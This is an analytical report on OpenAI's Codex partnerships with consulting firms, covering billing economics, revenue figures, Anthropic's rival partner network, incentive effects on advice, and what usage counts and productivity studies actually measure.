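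The fund is unlikely to change the business of a large consultancy. Cognizant has annual revenue of $21.1 billion, according to The Next Web, and the entire $150 million would be about 0.7% of that. The money could still influence a single project, for instance by paying for a free pilot that makes Codex look cheaper than a competing agent. A client could reasonably ask its consultancy whether OpenAI is paying for any of the work.

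Many of the other terms are private. OpenAI's price lists refer Enterprise customers to their own contracts for discounts, so outsiders can't tell what a bank or a consultancy pays for Codex. Nor can they tell whether the seven consultancies get a commission when a client signs up, or what the firms charge for a Codex project. B2B News' *Infosys partners with OpenAI on AI platform integration* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the agreement's financial details.

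### Why saving hours can cost a consultancy money

A consultancy that bills by the hour earns the difference between what the client pays for each hour and what that hour costs in wages and overheads. If a tool reduces the hours a project takes, the consultancy has fewer hours to bill.

A hypothetical project shows how much the effect of Codex on a consultancy's income depends on the contract. The project takes 10,000 hours, and the consultancy bills $60 an hour and spends $40 an hour. Codex then reduces the hours by 30% and costs the consultancy $20,000.

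| Arrangement | Client pays | Labor | Codex | Consultancy's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Codex | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| With Codex, billed by the hour | $420,000 | $280,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| With Codex, at the old fixed price | $600,000 | $280,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| With Codex, at a lower fixed price | $480,000 | $280,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |

Under hourly billing, the client gets all the savings and the consultancy loses 40% of its margin. At the old fixed price, the consultancy keeps them all and the client gets at most an earlier delivery. In the last row, the client saves $120,000 and the consultancy earns slightly less than before. The consultancy would break even at a fixed price of $500,000.

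The price of Codex has little effect on these figures. At 160 hours a month, 7,000 hours is about 44 months of one developer's work, so at OpenAI's average, Codex would cost between $4,400 and $8,800. Even if the client paid the whole $20,000, the margin under hourly billing would rise only to $140,000.

The $300,000 margin probably wouldn't last beyond the first contract. Other consultancies can buy Codex too, and one of them will offer a lower price when the contract comes up for renewal. If the work runs on the client's own Codex account, the client can also see from its usage reports how heavily the contractors rely on Codex.

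In the table, labor costs fall as soon as hours do. In practice, the consultancy may have no other work for its employees and still have to pay them. If it doesn't sell the 3,000 saved hours, labor still costs $400,000 and the hourly margin is zero. This could make a consultancy slow to introduce Codex on hourly contracts, even if its managers sincerely recommend it to others.

Fixed prices carry a different risk. If Codex can't run the client's old system and saves no time, the consultancy still has to finish the job, and its margin at a price of $480,000 would be only $60,000. A firm that has tried Codex on similar systems can set a safer price, which gives partners a commercial reason to use it in-house, as OpenAI asked them to.

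A consultancy could also keep hourly billing and raise its rate. It would need about $71 an hour to earn its original $200,000, and the client would still save $100,000. The higher rate may be hard to explain to a purchasing department that compares suppliers by hourly rate.

### More projects or less outsourcing

In the hopeful case for the consultancies, companies will order more software when it costs less. Most large companies have put off some work for years because of the expense, such as replacing an old billing system or writing tests for a program that everyone is afraid to change. If Codex reduces the price of a project by 30%, some of this work becomes affordable.

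In the invented project, under hourly billing, each remaining hour brings in $60 and costs $40 in labor and about $2.86 in Codex charges, leaving a margin of $17.14. To earn $200,000 again, the consultancy would have to sell 11,667 hours. With Codex, those hours cover work that once took 16,667 hours, so clients would have to order two-thirds more software than before. At the lower fixed price, they would have to order 11% more.

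Profits and jobs can therefore move in different directions. Under either kind of contract, clients have to order 43% more work to keep employment at the original 10,000 hours. But if they order only 11% more at the lower fixed price, the consultancy earns as much as before with 22% fewer hours of labor, so it could cut back on hiring and still satisfy its shareholders.

A contract to maintain an insurer's claims system covers a roughly fixed number of faults and updates each year, and making each one cheaper won't create many more. Modernization has more room to grow because so much old code has yet to be updated. But a modernized system should need less upkeep, which might reduce the consultancies' later maintenance income.

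The pessimistic case is that clients will take the work back. Companies outsource programming partly because the consultancy's staff cost less than their own, and that saving shrinks when the work takes fewer hours. Say an in-house programmer costs $90 an hour, the consultancy charges $60, and supervising the consultancy costs the client $250,000 regardless of the size of the job:

- 10,000 hours: outsourcing saves $300,000 in labor, so the client is $50,000 better off.
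- 7,000 hours: it saves $210,000, so the client is $40,000 worse off.

These figures are also invented, and the result depends on supervision costs staying the same. That assumption seems plausible for the contract, the security checks and the meetings to explain what the client wants, but less so for code review. The client also has to find programmers who understand the system, and they may all work for the consultancy by now.

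OpenAI gets paid for Codex whether customers use it with a consultancy's help or on their own. Codex Labs trains customers' own teams, so it could help some companies rely less on the consultancies OpenAI has recruited. I expect this to happen first at companies that already have good programmers, and those that outsourced nearly everything years ago to need help for much longer.

### What Infosys's figures show

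Infosys's shares had fallen more than 22% in 2026 by 24 April, when B2B News reported on the OpenAI agreement. B2B News attributed the fall to investors' worries that AI would take over traditional outsourcing work, as well as to disappointing forecasts and the war between the United States and Iran. Much of the fall must have come before the Codex partnership, which was then only two days old. The fall is evidence that investors took the threat from AI seriously, but we can infer little from it about how they judged Infosys's response.

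At the same time, Infosys's AI services brought in ₹25 billion in the quarter that ended in December 2025, about 5.5% of its revenue and 30% more than a year earlier. That increase was about ₹6 billion. The rest of the business brought in about ₹430 billion, so a drop of less than 2% there would have cancelled out the gain.

The AI figure may also include work that Infosys would have had anyway. If Infosys uses an AI agent to modernize a bank's software, it can count the project as an AI service, though the bank might otherwise have paid for the same job under another name. AI revenue can therefore rise because the firm has changed how it works, even if clients aren't spending more in total.

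Headcount and total revenue would be a better test for Infosys and the other six firms. If revenue grows faster than headcount, the consultancy is probably keeping part of the savings. If revenue and headcount shrink at the same rate, clients are probably taking the savings or doing more of the work themselves. Currency movements, acquisitions and ordinary changes in demand also affect these figures, so one quarter of data wouldn't be enough to tell.

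### Custom software in place of packages

Consultancies also earn fees by installing packaged software, such as Salesforce for sales records, Workday for staff records and ServiceNow for internal support requests. Customers subscribe to these products and pay consultancies to adapt them.

The Next Web points out that Codex could undermine this business. It cites a Fortune report that investors had marked down Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow, partly because they feared that companies would use coding agents to build their own software. Large software vendors have long depended on consultancies such as Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant and CGI to sell and install their products. OpenAI has now recruited these firms to promote a tool that could replace some of those products.

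Another invented example shows when a company might switch from rented software to custom software. The company rents a package for $300,000 a year. Without Codex, a custom replacement would cost $600,000 to build and $150,000 a year to maintain, so it would pay for itself in four years. With Codex, the replacement would cost $480,000 to build and $100,000 a year to maintain, so it would pay for itself in 2.4 years. Many more managers would approve the second plan.

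Maintenance weakens this argument. A payroll vendor has to update its product for every change in tax law, but it can spread that work over thousands of customers. A company with its own payroll program has to notice each change, have Codex update the program and get someone to check the result. If maintenance still costs $250,000 a year, the custom program takes almost ten years to pay for itself. Companies are therefore more likely to replace a simple approval form or a reporting tool than their payroll or general ledger.

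When a client replaces a software package with its own application, the consultancies would lose fees for installing and adapting the package but could earn fees for building and maintaining the replacement. Whether they gain overall depends on which fees are larger. PwC could earn money either way, because it offers both to work with clients' existing packages and to help them build their own applications. The software vendor loses the subscription and has fewer ways to make up the income.

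### OpenAI's revenue since April

OpenAI receives only a small part of what a client spends on a consultancy project. In the invented billing example, the $20,000 for Codex is 3% to 5% of the client's payment. The consultancy's fees aren't OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI benefits mainly if the project leads to heavy use of its products for years afterwards.

OpenAI President Greg Brockman said on 4 November that the enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter while total annualized revenue rose 70%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that enterprise customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue. The two claims are consistent, since at those growth rates a 42.5% share at the end of June would have become 50% by the end of September. Dresser had forecast in April that OpenAI would reach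 this point at the end of the year, so it got there early.

The total was harder to establish. Annualized revenue estimates a year's sales from a recent period. OpenAI combines the money from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that the figure was nearing $70 billion, but the Financial Times reported on 8 October that it had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September.

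Most of the gap came from sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through one of them, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. They differ in which company they treat as controlling the customer relationship and responsible for delivering the product.

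If that adjustment was accurate and included nothing else, customers were buying at least $20 billion a year of OpenAI's products through cloud partners. Such sales would include Codex on Bedrock but not consulting fees.

*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) compares conflicting accounts of where the $70 billion figure came from. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors. The Financial Times attributed it to the investors themselves, and The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after Friar had told investors about the 70% growth.

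The $50 billion figure is better for judging OpenAI's progress. Reports had put annualized revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, halfway through the quarter. Given 70% growth over the quarter, ending near $50 billion implies about $38 billion at that point. The small difference may be partly because the August figure included some sales through Microsoft that OpenAI no longer received. Ending at $70 billion would imply about $54 billion in mid-August, well above the reports.

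On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, mostly through growth in business sales. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. Revenue would have to rise by 40% in December to reach $70 billion.

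The report partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, where OpenAI most needs the consultancies' clients to choose Codex. Landymore adds that customers hadn't increased their spending.

Codex use at the consultancies' clients might have grown in October and November without raising spending or OpenAI's revenue, because OpenAI also cut its prices. The sample task costs $0.40 with GPT-6.2 Sol, down from $0.50 with GPT-6 Sol. With the more expensive Astra models, its cost fell from $2.50 to $1.60. A customer that moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore run 56% more tasks for the same money, if each task used the same number of tokens.

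## How rivals use the same consultancies

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival for business customers, also has agreements with at least six of the seven consultancies that OpenAI named as Codex partners: Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, Infosys, PwC and TCS. Anthropic's models are called Claude, and its coding agent is Claude Code.

### Anthropic's agreements with the consultancies

Accenture announced a deal with Anthropic eight days after its deal with OpenAI. Anthropic (2025) wrote on 9 December that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude, and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code in Anthropic's largest deployment up to then. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) noted the resemblance to the OpenAI deal.

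Accenture and Anthropic also set up a joint business group and began selling a service for heads of IT. The service includes redesigned workflows, training, and a method for measuring how much Claude Code improves productivity. Clients who rely on that method depend on the firm that installed Claude Code to assess whether it was worth buying.

The other agreements followed within months. In February 2026, Infosys built Claude and Claude Code into its AI agent platform, according to Channel Dive. PwC expanded its agreement with Anthropic on 14 May, the same month it announced finance agents with OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026), PwC will give Claude Code to its US teams first, then extend it towards a global workforce of hundreds of thousands. PwC is also starting a finance practice built on Claude.

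PwC described client work closer to legacy modernization than anything CGI, Cognizant or Infosys reported about Codex in April. One project involves a program in COBOL, an old language still common on mainframes. The program turned out four times larger than planned, but the work, still under way, was on schedule and under budget. Another client, an insurer, cut its underwriting time from ten weeks to ten days. PwC didn't name either client. Anthropic also reported "delivery improvements of up to 70%" across this work, but the insurer's cut was at least 80%, so the two figures must measure different things.

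In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that TCS would give Claude to 50,000 of its employees, about one in twelve. TCS's banking product teams would use Claude Code for programming and IT operations.

Cognizant has gone further with Claude Code, running the agent inside its software engineering platform, Flowsource. The platform supplies the project's specifications and coding standards and evaluates the output before production. Anthropic reports that more than 30,000 Cognizant employees have completed Claude training. In one client project, a Claude system cut contract review time by up to 40% and extracted information with just over 88% accuracy, so someone still has to check the results.

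Anthropic has also signed up two of the largest accounting firms, Deloitte and KPMG, which aren't among the seven Codex partners. Deloitte is making Claude available to 470,000 people and KPMG to more than 276,000. Like the figures for ChatGPT Enterprise licences at CGI and Tata, these numbers measure only access.

### The Claude Partner Network

Anthropic launched its partner program in March 2026, three months before OpenAI announced one. It committed $100 million to training, technical support and shared marketing, compared with OpenAI's $150 million. In June it added three tiers, which Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) defines as follows:

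| Tier | Certified people | Customers using Claude in production | Public customer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, in at least three regions | 15 |

A certified person counts only if they have used Claude in the past 90 days. Anthropic checks the numbers every quarter and lists them in a public directory. This gives clients more information for judging a firm than OpenAI's tiers, which depend partly on how many sales the firm is pursuing with OpenAI. HFS Research's *Deployment creds mark out Anthropic’s top tier partners* called the top tier "procurement-grade evidence".

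Anthropic's partner tiers count live customers and don't measure how well the systems work, so a firm with 100 small successes and 50 failures would qualify for the top tier. Anthropic also awarded the top tier quickly. TCS announced its Global Premier partnership on 11 June, eight days after Anthropic introduced the tiers, in the same deal that brought TCS into the network. TCS may already have had 100 customers using Claude. cioNetworks' *TCS Deepens AI Ties with OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI* (2026) reported in April that TCS was working "significantly" with Anthropic. But Anthropic didn't give the number when it announced the partnership.

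Anthropic publishes the number of people certified, which OpenAI does not. *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* (Millward, 2026) reports that this number rose from 10,000 in June to about 75,000 at the end of August. Those people held about 85,000 certifications, or 1.1 each. OpenAI's partners had nearly 300,000 badges by November, which might belong to about 158,000 people.

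Anthropic's certification requires an exam, but people can earn an OpenAI badge just by completing training, so it is better to compare badges with completions of Anthropic's free courses. More than 400,000 people had already finished those courses in July, so Anthropic probably isn't behind OpenAI in the number of people it has trained.

About 42,000 companies had registered for Anthropic's network by August, but the certified people work at fewer than 2,000 of them. So registration has meant little so far for most of the others.

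### Ode and the plan with Hg

On 4 May 2026, a week before OpenAI launched its Deployment Company, Anthropic and three investment firms announced a similar business. Its engineers find work that Claude could do for a company, build the system and support it over the long term. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as typical customers. The business took the name Ode in July.

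Ode has about $1.5 billion in commitments. Anthropic and the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman committed roughly $300 million each, and Goldman Sachs about $150 million, according to JBizNews' *Anthropic Forms $1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Services Firm* (2026). The five other investors account for the remaining $450 million or so. If ownership is proportional to investment, Anthropic has about a fifth of Ode. Blackstone (2026) described the business as a standalone entity with Anthropic engineers working inside its team.

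| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Partner program | Announced June 2026; $150 million | Launched March 2026; $100 million |
| Credentials | Nearly 300,000 badges (November) | About 85,000 certifications (August) |
| Services company | OpenAI Deployment Company, 11 May 2026 | Ode, announced 4 May 2026 |
| Its funding | More than $4 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Its ownership | OpenAI owns most of it and controls it | Standalone, with Anthropic as one of nine investors |
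| Its first engineers | About 150 people from Tomoro | The staff of Fractional AI |

Ode bought Fractional AI, an engineering firm in San Francisco, in May. Fractional had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months and ended the partnership when it joined Ode, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). Millward's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (2026) reports that Ode bought a second firm, Casper Studios, in August.

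Ode describes itself as "Claude-first", meaning it uses Anthropic's models where it can and rivals' models where it can't, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. By contrast, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* put the chance of OpenAI's deployment business choosing an Anthropic model at "nil", even where it was the better choice. Ode is nominally freer to use rivals' models, but with Anthropic's engineers in its team, it will probably do so only when Claude clearly can't do the job.

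Anthropic has tried to reassure the consultancies. It says that systems integrators lead the work for the largest companies and that Ode adds capacity for mid-sized ones. Steve Corfield, who runs its partnerships, told Millward that Anthropic has few employees and wants to grow through partners. Anthropic has divided customers more clearly than OpenAI has, but consultancies also want mid-sized clients. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the new business as direct competition for the world's largest consulting firms.

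The competition may soon reach Europe. In *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg plan to open a consultancy in London and Berlin by the end of 2026. It would mainly serve companies that sell software to businesses.

In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that the AI companies and private equity firms behind these ventures were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers. Charging for results would avoid the income lost under hourly billing, but the client and the supplier would have to agree in advance on what counts as a result and how much of it to credit to the AI.

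### Google, Microsoft and Cognition

Google has the largest partner fund of the companies HFS Research compared in July. Its cloud business committed $750 million, five times as much as OpenAI, and placed its own engineers inside seven global systems integrators. On 23 April, two days after OpenAI named its Codex partners, Capgemini (2026) announced teams that would work alongside Google's forward deployed engineers at client companies.

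Microsoft awards "Frontier" badges to its partners. It also owns GitHub, whose Copilot is one of the four coding tools Cognizant certifies staff in.

Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, is much smaller than these companies but began working with Infosys before OpenAI did. Infosys (2026) announced on 7 January that it had used Devin for six months and would extend it to its internal teams and its clients. It reported significant improvements in quality and efficiency but gave no measurements.

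### One consultancy, several suppliers

Infosys adopted three coding agents in less than four months: Devin in January, Claude Code in February and Codex in April. It planned to combine both Devin and Codex with Topaz Fabric and use them to modernize old software. A bank that hired Infosys in May could have been given any of the three. Devin may have had an advantage, because Infosys's financial services practice was already using it with clients.

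TCS announced partnerships with OpenAI in February, the French AI company Mistral in May and Anthropic in June. The Anthropic agreement includes Claude Code, which competes directly with Codex. The Mistral agreement overlaps less with Codex. It covers Forge, a system that lets a company build AI models from its own data. TCS was the first global systems integrator to offer Forge.

Cognizant has large delivery groups for both OpenAI and Claude. Capgemini has invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, but on its page *Advancing trusted enterprise AI with Anthropic* it calls itself a Global Premier partner of Anthropic and offers clients Claude Code.

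OpenAI would probably gain little by asking these firms for exclusivity. Many of their clients already have a preferred AI supplier, and a consultancy that worked only with Codex would have to turn some of them away.

### What a client gains from a neutral adviser

A consultancy that knows several coding agents can compare them on the client's code. For example, one agent may work better with a repository on the client's servers, while another is cheaper for writing tests. The consultancy can also help the client switch agents, because it already knows how the old system starts and which tests to trust.

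Switching matters because the best model changes faster than a large company can buy software, and a maintenance contract might last five years. HFS Research wrote in its July comparison that Anthropic had four of the five best models, but noted that this didn't account for an OpenAI model released the day before.

Constellation Research argues that a partner should act on the customer's behalf, and expects executives to worry about being locked in if they hire OpenAI's own services business. Cognizant makes a similar pitch, promising staff who can work with any model and any cloud. But it describes fitting AI into "whatever stack the client has already chosen", which is more useful to a client who is settled on a stack than to one who wants to be told if it was the wrong choice.

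Tony Olzak, technology chief of the reseller Trace3, told Millward that his firm can combine products from many suppliers and expand a system after an AI company's engineers build the first version. Olzak expects those engineers to create more work for firms like Trace3.

### How payments and targets affect advice

A consultancy that takes money from several AI companies isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI would pay $50,000 towards a client's pilot and Anthropic would pay $40,000. The consultancy would get only $10,000 more for recommending Codex over Claude Code, and its duty to the client should easily outweigh that. But it would get at least $40,000 more for recommending either of them than for recommending a free model the client could run itself, or leaving the old program alone. Agreements with more suppliers reduce the consultancy's bias between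 their products, but not its bias towards recommending one of them.

Targets can influence a consultancy's recommendations more than payments do when the firm is near a threshold. A firm with 98 customers using Claude in production needs two more to reach Anthropic's top tier, so it has a reason to recommend Claude to its next two clients even if Codex would suit them slightly better. Anthropic doesn't base a firm's tier on the business the firm refers to it, which removes one source of pressure. But it still gives credit for those referrals and has promised rewards that grow with a partner's deployments.

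Some relationships go beyond selling. Capgemini will share in the Deployment Company's profits. KPMG is Anthropic's preferred partner for private equity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and several private equity firms own part of Ode. In September, Accenture agreed to help evaluate Anthropic's models independently. Anthropic writes on its *Partnerships* page that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture will therefore evaluate the models of a company whose products it sells, and clients would want to know how it keeps the two jobs separate.

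A consultancy's reputation gives it a reason to resist these incentives. A cautious client could still have two coding agents attempt the same twenty tasks from its backlog. The client's own engineers should judge the results without knowing which agent produced them.

### Which company is ahead

Anthropic appears to be ahead of OpenAI among business customers, though each measure counts something different.

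Ramp's AI Index measures the share of companies using Ramp's expense service that pay each AI supplier. In April 2026, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. A company can pay both, and the index doesn't weight companies by how many subscriptions they have. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey of very large companies, OpenAI was well ahead in overall use and Anthropic was ahead in software development.

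When Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture in December 2025, it said that its share of the business market had grown from 24% to 40% and that Claude Code had more than half of the AI coding market. These figures are based on spending estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has a stake in Anthropic and is therefore not an independent source.

Avasant's *Anthropic Gains Enterprise Momentum Through Expanding Partner Engagements* reports that the number of Anthropic customers spending over $1 million a year rose from about a dozen to more than 500 in two years.

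Revenue is the most recent measure. Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is an annual pace of $68 billion, compared with nearly $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of September. Most of the gap may come from accounting, because OpenAI's figure would be close to $70 billion by Anthropic's method. But roughly half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, and Anthropic depends on them much less, so Anthropic's lead in business sales is probably large by either method.

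OpenAI may have been catching up. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing 144% the quarter before, while Brockman said OpenAI's enterprise business doubled. The growth rates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's is based on sales over whole quarters and Brockman was talking about annualized revenue.

In May 2026, Gartner named OpenAI a Leader in its Magic Quadrant for enterprise coding agents, a chart that rates suppliers on their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. OpenAI reports that Gartner recognized Codex's sandboxing, company controls and choice of places to run. Several suppliers can be Leaders at once, so the label doesn't mean Gartner ranked Codex above Claude Code. Gartner evaluated Codex before OpenAI added GPT-5.5 to it, and Gartner describes its publications as opinions, not statements of fact.

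### Whether consultancies affect the choice of agent

None of these measures shows that consultancies influence which coding agent a company chooses. The timing suggests consultancies contributed little to Anthropic's early lead. By Menlo's estimate, Claude Code already had more than half the coding market on the day of the Accenture deal, three months before Anthropic launched its partner program. Anthropic's agreements with Cognizant and Deloitte in 2025 may have helped a little. Ramp's clients probably include many young companies that would never hire a global systems integrator.

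The consultancies do affect the figures through their own purchases. When Deloitte gives 470,000 people access to Claude, or Accenture gives Claude Code to tens of thousands of developers, Anthropic's sales can rise even if no client does the same. The ChatGPT Enterprise licences at CGI and Accenture can raise OpenAI's sales in the same way.

Measuring the consultancies' influence would require knowing which agent each client preferred before it hired the consultancy and which one it used a year later. Anthropic's public directory comes closest. It lists the number of live Claude customers for each partner, but doesn't distinguish clients that insisted on Claude from the start from those that the consultancy persuaded.

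## What usage figures and productivity studies show

OpenAI had more than 4 million weekly Codex users when it launched Codex Labs on 21 April 2026. By mid-October the published number was above 40 million, but in July OpenAI had changed what it counts, so the two numbers aren't comparable. A company that pays a consultancy cares less about how many people use Codex than about whether its own software improves or ships sooner.

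### Usage after the launch

| Date (2026) | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April | over 4 million | Codex |
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | over 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| about 21 August | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| mid-October | over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

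Growth slowed after the launch. Codex had grown from 3 million users to 4 million in about two weeks. It took around six weeks to reach 5 million, which OpenAI announced on 2 June, and nearly six more to reach 6 million.

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, on 9 July. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that the number of Codex users reached 6 million on 12 July and 7 million about a day later. It had passed 10 million by 21 July. 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that Sottiaux, the head of Codex, confirmed 20 million in August. Sottiaux mentioned only Codex, but internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for the coding and office products combined.

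IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the 35 million figure at its developer conference. That is about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users given in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The latest figure, 40 million, is less certain because it appears in an AI-generated summary attached to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the technology publication Every.

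### How the July merger changed the count

On the day GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app. It also launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other office tasks, and began publishing a single usage figure for Codex and ChatGPT Work.

Until then, everyone in the count had chosen to use a coding agent. Since then, a claims clerk who has used ChatGPT for two years could join that week's count by having ChatGPT Work turn some notes into a spreadsheet, without writing or changing any software.

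字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) pointed out that outsiders can't tell how many users are existing Codex users who moved to the new app and how many are ChatGPT users who tried these functions for the first time. OpenAI also hadn't yet explained what counts as active use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) added that the 10 million figure counts weekly users, not paid seats.

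ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in July, so 1.4% of them trying one of the two products would be enough to account for the rise from 6 million to 20 million. Some of them will have become regular users, but a weekly count includes both regular users and people who tried a product once.

OpenAI also temporarily removed the five-hour usage limit from the Plus, Business and Pro plans that month, and it reset everyone's allowance as the number of users passed successive millions. Sam Altman said that use of the agents had grown 2.5 times in a week. The number of users grew by perhaps 60% that week, from somewhat over 5 million to 8 million, so average use per person rose by roughly half. Either the better model or the looser limits could explain that increase, and they arrived within days of each other.

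### The users who don't program

In June, OpenAI reported that about 20% of Codex users were "knowledge workers", who use it for reports, spreadsheets, research and similar work. It said this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

Two months later, knowledge workers apparently still made up 20% of Codex users. Jason Adae, who runs OpenAI's partnerships with AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave that figure to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s New AWS Director On ‘Significant’ Codex, ChatGPT And Bedrock Opportunity*. It doesn't fit well with the growth rates. If there were 4 million developers and 1 million knowledge workers to begin with, and the second group grew three times as fast until the total reached 10 million, knowledge workers would be about 31% of users. Adae may have been repeating the June figure, or office workers may have gone to ChatGPT Work instead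 and so not been counted as Codex users.

OpenAI has also published growth by department for its enterprise customers. Since February, weekly Codex users had grown 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering. These multiples reflect each department's starting point more than its share of users. A company that had 2 lawyers and 1,000 engineers using Codex in February would now have 216 lawyers and 5,000 engineers using it, so engineering would have added almost 19 times as many users as legal.

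The rise in legal and finance users is more a second market for the consultancies than a sign of success in their first. It suits PwC, which wants tax specialists to build their own tools, but it doesn't help a bank that hired an integrator to replace a COBOL program.

### OpenAI's studies of how people use Codex

OpenAI published two studies in June. *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), a short report, found that the fastest-growing tasks among knowledge workers were data analysis, research and writing documents.

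The second study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), is much more detailed. It compares people with individual accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI's own staff, up to 11 June. The researchers measured use mainly in output tokens and sorted requests with automated classifiers, so they didn't read users' messages.

| | Individual accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
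|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of all output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

A small group of business users generated most of the tokens. By these figures, the average Codex user with a business account produced about ten times as many tokens on Codex as the average active user produced on ChatGPT. The same pattern holds among engineers at business customers. Codex accounted for 88.3% of their combined tokens, but the average engineer generated 26.8% of their tokens with it. A manager who looks only at total usage could think that a whole department had adopted Codex when most of it had not.

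Tokens are also a poor measure of work done. An agent that needs four attempts to pass the tests generates more tokens than one that succeeds on the first. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, but almost certainly did not do 13 times as much legal work.

Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The sample was 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so it excludes business customers. The increase is good evidence that people ask for bigger tasks than they used to, but the figures don't measure how often Codex finished those tasks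 properly or how much of the result people kept.

OpenAI's own staff are the extreme case. OpenAI says its average worker spent less than 10% of their tokens on Codex through August 2025, but every department now uses it as its main AI tool for work. In June, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours a day. The busiest 1% had at least 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires running several agents at once. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, know the models well and can consult the people who build them. Johnston and colleagues say OpenAI isn't representative of other organizations.

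Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, stressed that every number in the study comes from the company that sells the product. All six researchers list an OpenAI affiliation, two of them as paid contractors from universities, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reviewed the paper. The usage data are probably accurate, since OpenAI would gain little from inventing them and some of the figures, such as the 17.3%, are unflattering. The bigger limitation is that the main measures all concern activity.

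### A measured result from a customer

OpenAI reports that Virgin Atlantic's engineers use Codex to refactor legacy code (restructure it without changing what it does) in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. If two weeks means 80 hours of work, that is 160 times faster.

OpenAI gave no method of measurement alongside the claim, and several details would change its meaning:

- The two weeks could be a record of earlier jobs, an estimate from a plan, or somebody's guess.
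- They could include days when the engineer was doing something else.
- The 30 minutes could cover the whole job or only the time until Codex stopped.
- The example could be typical or the best one that the airline had.

The third point matters most for a live airline system. If review and testing take three working days with or without Codex, the whole job falls from 13 days to just over 3. That would still be an excellent result, but the job would be about four times faster rather than 160.

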